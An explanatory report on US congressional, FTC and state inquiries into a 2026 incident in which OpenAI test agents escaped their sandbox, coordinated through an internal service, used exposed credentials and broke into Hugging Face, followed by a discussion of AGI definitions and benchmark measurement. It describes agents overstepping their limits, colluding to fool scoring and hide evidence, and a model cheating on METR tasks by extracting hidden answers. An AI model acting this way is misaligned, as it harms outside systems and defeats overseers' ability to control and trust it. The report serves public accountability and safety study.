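The next inquiries concerned child safety. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired another Judiciary subcommittee, then wrote to Meta to request documents. On 16 September he held a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Two days later he demanded documents from Altman about the risks ChatGPT posed to young users, according to Bloomberg Government's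 *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers on the day of the hearing. X had similarly announced a moderation centre before its chief executive testified in 2024.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing models' dangerous abilities, appeared instead on 17 December. He was probably better able than Amodei to explain how the attack worked, but less able to answer for the company's decisions. Anthropic had already published the main facts before the hearing. A House inquiry in 2026 examined American companies' use of Chinese AI models, so it concerned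 the choices of AI customers more than the conduct of American developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents escaped their closed test environment, found login credentials on the public internet, and used them to break into Hugging Face's systems. This incident is the best case for judging what Congress adds to other sources of information, because members of both parties asked about it, OpenAI published a long account, and outside researchers saw some of the raw evidence.

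OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a task it could not complete without internet access. It tried to get access by attacking Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attack failed, but within days other agents were using Artifactory to leave notes for one another. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving these notes and going online without permission.

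On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff responding to another alert found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July.

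The next day agents began exploiting a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th and said so publicly on the 21st. It also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

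For anyone asking what the company knew, the most important statement in OpenAI's account is that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Yet the responders had identified the message board on 27 June. Either the responders did not pass this on or their managers did not grasp what it meant. The incident tickets and staff messages from those ten days would probably show which.

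### The House letters and OpenAI's reply

Congress made its first and most modest request on 31 July, when the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing. The letter carries the names of the Republican chair, Andy Ogles, and the ranking member, Delia Ramirez (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened, and they pointed out that the safeguards on commercial models can stop defenders from using those models to investigate a break-in. Even if OpenAI agreed, the public was unlikely to learn much from a private briefing.

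House Democrats then wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. According to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), 51 members signed the two letters. The 10 August letter to OpenAI, signed by 29 members led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked the company to publish its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

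Many of the questions were good. The members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, who had decided this and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. They also asked whether any model had left instructions to help later models escape control, as Reuters had reported. Their last question was what OpenAI still did not know. But the members were in the minority, so they could not compel an answer.

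OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. By then it had published its technical report, which covered much of the requested timeline and identified the two models involved. Casar (2026) responded on 2 September that OpenAI had mostly pointed to already public material, including its own blog post and conference presentation, the METR and Redwood report, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. He called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September.

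Accounts differ on whether OpenAI gave the members any logs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had eventually provided some of them. Casar, who received the reply, wrote that OpenAI had failed to release the logs as asked. The disagreement may be over whether the excerpts in the published reports count as logs.

Casar listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open. Several concern records that should already exist, so a subpoena could reach them:

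- the instructions and scoring incentives OpenAI gave the models
- the decision classifying the models under the safety framework
- any notice to law enforcement or a government agency
- records of earlier tests in which monitoring had been disconnected

OpenAI might have to do new work to answer other questions, such as how many times its models had gone online without permission. Casar complained that the company's reply acknowledged earlier activity in May and June without describing or counting it. The technical report describes some of that activity but doesn't give a full count. Casar also wanted OpenAI to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again. The company could make that promise, but no document would show whether it could keep it.

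Casar wrote that OpenAI had allowed evaluations to continue after each warning sign, which is slightly harsher than the evidence supports. His account is accurate for 27 June. After the 5 July alert, however, the company shut down the compromised service and made repairs before resuming two days later. The repairs were plainly inadequate, but OpenAI had tried to fix the problem rather than ignoring it.

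### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two reviewers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, two days before the first letter from the House, so the letter did not prompt their review. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

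OpenAI let the reviewers examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, so critics have described the limits in two ways, both fair. Casar objected to the longer window, while Blumenthal (2026), citing the *New York Times*, complained in a letter to Altman that the reviewers had received data on only one week.

The limits on subject matter mattered more than the dates. Wijk and colleagues could not examine the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their work can therefore support a detailed account of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's account of when its staff noticed and how they responded.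 OpenAI said it had also hired advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

Within their scope, the reviewers found much that OpenAI might have preferred not to publicise. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many were working on the test's impossible tasks, and they cooperated to fool the scoring software. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Early accounts, including the Democrats' August letter, had assumed they were looking for the answers.

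Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He also cited the reviewers' own warnings about relying on AI for the analysis. OpenAI did choose whom to invite, but the reviewers took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they said OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set an excellent precedent. OpenAI publicly told its Senate critics that it had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That is true, but it does not explain why the logs, or at least a redacted sample, had to stay private.

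METR says future independent investigators should be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents, The Decoder reported. For the deepest investigations, it also recommends experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The reviewers in this case had staff interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but not the main model or its training data, so they could say much less about how training had produced the agents' reasoning than about the reasoning itself.

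### Hawley's investigation

Unlike Casar and his colleagues, Hawley could call hearings. By 2026 he chaired the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On 9 September he sent Altman a six-page letter with 16 questions and a broad request for documents, due on 1 October. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was acting on the findings of OpenAI's own investigation.

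Hawley asked why OpenAI kept testing after it saw signs of misbehaviour. He also asked the company to disclose every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. Those records are the most likely to show what the company knew, and no outsider had published them.

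He had already reached a conclusion, however. His letter called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and accused the company of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. OpenAI's report supports part of this, since staff knew about the message board on 27 June and about the takeover of Artifactory on 5 July. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The METR and Redwood report cannot settle the point, because it did not examine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour.

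Blumenthal sent a letter the same day with seven questions, asking for answers by 24 September. He relied partly on claims by outside researchers that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website over several weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June. If they are right, the company's account of the summer left out something important. A congressional committee could test the claim by comparing the posts with OpenAI's network logs, but Blumenthal's letter alone does not corroborate it. He also asked when the OpenAI board's safety committee learned of the breaches, and whether the board had rejected any of that committee's recommendations.

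Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. Those agencies employ people who could read the agents' logs.

It is unclear whether OpenAI answered Hawley by 1 October. Mother Jones had predicted that the company probably would not comply, given its record with the House, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. In mid-October, news reports about subpoenas to OpenAI from other bodies mentioned none from Congress. This is weak evidence that none existed, because a committee can issue a subpoena without announcing it. Hawley could not simply have signed one on the authority of his parent committee's chair, because Rand Paul of Kentucky held that position.

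### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley held his hearing the day before OpenAI's answers were due, so senators questioned witnesses without having those answers. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Those meetings may have informed the members who attended, but they produced no sworn public testimony.

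The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's page for *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Chris Painter, president of METR, as the first witness. The others were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company; and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. All five took an oath. None worked for OpenAI at the time, and Painter was not one of the three people who had reviewed the transcripts.

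Painter's account of the attack largely repeated his colleagues' report. He told senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious project to cheat the test and hide the evidence. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas the METR and Redwood report gave the total as tens of thousands. Both accounts give the same number of agents that joined the attack, but a committee writing a report would need to ask Painter which total was right.

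Chris Painter stressed in his written statement that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he also urged companies and the government to publish more about models' abilities, safeguards and failures. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, worried that nobody knew how many incidents had gone unreported, and no witness could tell him because that information was in the companies' files.

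The other witnesses were more useful on what was happening elsewhere and on what the law should say. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would take until AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, explaining that researchers studying one OpenAI model the previous year had already found reasoning that people could not fully understand. Gaudette described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

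Ohm explained that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when an AI agent acts without a person telling it to. He recommended strict liability, meaning that a developer would pay for certain serious harms even if it had not been careless. Hawley's narrower proposal would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly.

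Hawley said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat to humanity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Three weeks earlier, he had promised that his investigation would look into "growing allegations" of that risk, and he had cited Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The hearing gave him no good way to test those estimates, but his liability bill does not depend on them. A court can decide whether a company was reckless in letting an agent crash a hospital's computers without deciding whether AI is an existential threat.

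The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Several Republicans worried more about falling behind China than about holding developers liable. In the next letter, also from the House, twenty Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 31 October 2026).

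### Who established the facts

| Fact | Who established it | Evidence | What Congress added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which suspected an autonomous agent | Its own investigation, announced on 16 July | Nothing |
| The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI | Its internal records, after an alert on 19 July | Nothing |
| The agents ran code on 41 machines and took four private repositories | OpenAI | Its reconstruction of the attack | Casar asked what had become of the stolen data |
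| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues | Over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | Painter repeated the figures under oath |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Wijk and colleagues | Agents' messages and chains of thought | Sworn testimony to the same effect |
| OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July | OpenAI | Its account of internal alerts and responses | Publicity, and requests for the underlying records |
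| Agents also used a German website to communicate | Outside researchers; OpenAI's role remains a matter for confirmation | Nearly 20,000 posts on the site | Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it had known |
| How often OpenAI's agents had exceeded their limits | Nobody, publicly | The company's logs might show it | Three separate requests for a list or count |

Congress had not publicly established any of the main facts by the end of October, but it had put some of them on the record under oath. Casar also identified gaps in OpenAI's account that a reader of the technical report could easily miss. Congressional pressure may also have made the company more open. OpenAI gave the reviewers their fullest set of transcripts in mid-August, after the first letters, but the reviewers said this was to fix gaps they had noted in their own draft. By then, OpenAI was also facing press coverage, state officials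 and an angry company in its own industry.

Some evidence of a wider pattern came from bodies that test models themselves. The Democrats' August letter cited a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts during the institute's tests. The institute did not need a subpoena to learn this because it was running the model.

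### Binding demands from states and the FTC

State and federal enforcement agencies moved from sending letters to using compulsory powers faster than Congress did. In their preservation request of 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

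The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies. It reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other companies later, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC takes testimony for its own investigations, and a congressional committee must summon its own witnesses. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* therefore appears to be mistaken in suggesting that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress.

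Federal law lets the FTC order a company to file written reports and answer written questions, as well as produce existing documents. A congressional committee's subpoena may not be able to compel new written material. If nobody at OpenAI has counted how often its agents exceeded their limits, the FTC has a clearer legal basis than a committee for ordering the company to prepare a count. The FTC can also ask a federal court to enforce its demand without first needing a vote in either chamber of Congress.

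The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, and a company could comply with that law and still have a weak system for containing its agents. Investigators concerned with privacy promises and advertising may have little reason to ask how OpenAI classified an unreleased model that no consumer ever used. Congress can ask because the answer might support a new law.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued in California on 29 September, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit". Eight state attorneys general sued the company in mid-October, alleging that it had violated consumer protection laws. If the cases reach discovery, both could force OpenAI to disclose internal records to its opponents.

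### Whether a committee can get evidence from other investigators

A committee has a good legal claim to what the FTC collects. The Federal Trade Commission Act restricts the agency's disclosure of confidential material, but it does not bar disclosure to a congressional committee or subcommittee. The agency must tell the company when a committee asks for anything the company has marked confidential. This exception would not give Casar a right to the files as an individual member.

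Getting the files during an open investigation would be harder. Agencies usually resist because disclosure could reveal their strategy or make a case look political. A committee also has reason to be cautious, because a clumsy inquiry could help the company under investigation. In *Pillsbury v. Federal Trade Commission* (1966), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against the food company because senators had questioned the agency's chairman too closely about the case while it was pending. That ruling concerned a case the commissioners were judging, so it does not stop a committee from asking for documents.

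States have more room to refuse congressional demands for records. In 2016 the House Science Committee subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts for records of their investigations into ExxonMobil and climate change. Both refused, arguing that Congress had no authority to supervise state law enforcement, and the committee never took them to court. A committee that wanted California's OpenAI file would do better to request it than to subpoena it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows state officials to pass developers' reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government. But the Hugging Face break-in may not have required such a report, because the law defines critical incidents largely in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk.

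Getting the documents from the company is easier. A committee can subpoena OpenAI for copies of everything it has given the FTC or California, and committees often make such requests. OpenAI would struggle to call this burdensome because its lawyers would already have found and sorted the documents. But the committee would receive only what the other investigators had asked for, so it would still need its own demand for the June and July incident tickets, the safety classification of the research model and any messages about whether to stop the tests.

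## What it means to say a system is near artificial general intelligence

The statement that a system is near artificial general intelligence (AGI) combines several claims, so no company record can show it to be true the way OpenAI's incident tickets could show when its managers learned about the agents' message board. Someone who makes that statement has a definition of AGI in mind, believes that present systems have reached a certain level, and expects the remaining progress to take little time. Often they also assume that AI will speed up AI research.

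People can agree on a system's test score and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and declared that the AGI era had begun, based on a 99.9% score on a set of unfamiliar puzzles, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had measured that score itself and called the results a major milestone, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

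### What counts as AGI

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not say how to count the work, or whether the AI has to beat an average worker or a good one. OpenAI now puts less weight on the term. The principles Sam Altman published in 2026 deal more with AI's present effects, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

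Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, proposed six levels of performance, from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (outperforming everyone). A Level 1, or "emerging", system does about as well as an unskilled adult or slightly better. Level 2 requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult, Level 3 the 90th percentile and Level 4 the 99th. Each level has a narrow version and a general one. The chess computer Deep Blue reached Level 4 in its narrow field, but no general system had done so, according to a summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Google DeepMind has since added a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match. One reason, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), is that policymakers struggle to govern a technology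 whose progress nobody can measure properly.

Another approach is to measure AI systems with tests adapted from human intelligence tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing long-term memories.

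Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with full marks on everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, yet it might forget what it learned the day before. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ten abilities have the advantage that a developer cannot quietly drop the ones its model fails. It also points out that the definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. The charter requires autonomy, so a system that answers every question well but never finishes a project alone could meet one definition and not the other.

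ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a different standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is roughly Google DeepMind's Level 3, but without allowing weaker performance in any area.

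| Definition | Can a system qualify with one serious weakness? | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if it still outperforms people at most valuable work | The wording does not exclude it |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Yes, if it reaches the level on most tasks | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No |
| ARC Prize | No, if people can learn the missing skill | The wording does not exclude it |
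| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Only as a minor part of a job |

### One model, two verdicts

Whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and other 2023 chatbots at Level 1, "emerging AGI". GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable than those systems, so on that scale it is already a form of AGI, and people can argue only about its level.

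By the charter's definition, it does not appear to be AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capability. None of the six met the institute's standard for an employee.

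A test that covers more of the economy than one research institute gives a similar result. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. Anthropic's Fable 5, an earlier version of the model that Hong tested, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was new. That is a sixfold improvement, but the charter's definition requires a system to outperform people at most work, not just match them.

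OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra are more favourable. In a test of analysts' work on real spreadsheets and reports, the model got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An employer would find that useful but would still need someone to check the answers, because nobody would know in advance which were wrong.

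One person could therefore say that AGI already exists and another that it is years away, without disagreeing about anything the model can do.

### What the puzzle scores measured

ARC-AGI-3, the test behind OpenAI's September claim, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and found that people can solve every one.

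ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the foundation ran the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

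The 99.9% run was also cheaper, costing $18,817 compared with $26,098. When Astra used OpenAI's memory features with reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness.

News reports widely compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web, which had made the comparison itself, later explained that the older model's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the new model scored 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in a few months. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Earlier models may therefore have had some of the ability but lacked the right software.

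The standard score is better for comparing developers, but the other may better reflect what Astra can do, since a person playing the game does not lose her train of thought after every move. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, so on its view the lower, standard score still matters.

Astra also learned efficiently. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI could finish the games. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Parity on the benchmark is a limited result because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while a person starting a new job often has to find out what the goal is, and the goal may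 change.

The published headline score depended on which run OpenAI chose. A draft the company sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at the maximum reasoning setting, but the best result came at a lower setting. The difference is trivial here, but choosing the best of several runs could matter more on a test where results vary widely.

### Time horizons and the problem of cheating

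METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped review the Hugging Face incident, measures AI models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours or that an employer could rely on it for a ten-hour job.

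METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it treated these cheating attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
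| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

Assuming a 40-hour work week, the estimates range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks, and the upper end of the widest interval is more than five years. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the question is whether the model will do the job it was given. But finding a hidden answer also takes skill, and the tests were not designed to measure that skill.

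METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR said this did not change its conclusions.

On 20 November, METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

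An independent reanalysis suggests that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimated number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the estimated horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The analyst could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

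### Checkable tasks and everything else

Most of these results come from tasks where a computer can check the answer, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

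METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good experiments is a large part of research, so the first result matters for any forecast that relies on AI doing research by itself.

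Data from inside the companies points to a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster, which could explain part of the difference. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the projections would be three to four times longer than Naam's estimates.

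A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the rate in METR's latest update. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether performance on real work is improving as fast as performance on the benchmarks. Naam says it is not, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the benchmarks will become a worse guide to AGI as scores rise. But a few months of data from one company are weak evidence, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks.

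### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published evidence that their models were taking over research work. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work.

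Neither claim measures how much faster research is going. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude does used to take 26% of everyone's time, and Claude now does it instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole job would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work, unless it also helped people with the rest.

In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

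METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic between August and October. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

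When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam adds that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

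It is also hard to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80% and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of it. Anthropic's staff estimated a far larger effect from AI, reporting on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in May, partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects. Even if the staff are right, they may now spend more time waiting for experiments to run on limited chips.

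The difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "about twice" is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed it. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds its own successors. OpenAI has a similar scale. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" but not "Critical" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at the "High" level, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

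Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also reported no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help forecasters judge whether the speed-up will grow, hold steady or fade.

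### Why the forecasts differ so much

Forecasters could agree on the definition of AGI, the measurements and how much AI is speeding up progress this year, and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose the remaining progress would take ten years at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and keeps it there, the wait falls to five years. If the pace doubles again each year, to four times the old rate in the second year and eight times in the third, the wait falls to two and a half years. If the doubling lasts only one year, the wait is nine years.

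The ten-year figure is invented, and no test can supply the real one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares capability scores with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of heating, but an extra point on a benchmark may reflect a small or huge improvement in ability. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores have the same limitation. GPT-5's 57% does not mean developers have done 57% of the work, because the missing abilities may be the hardest to build.

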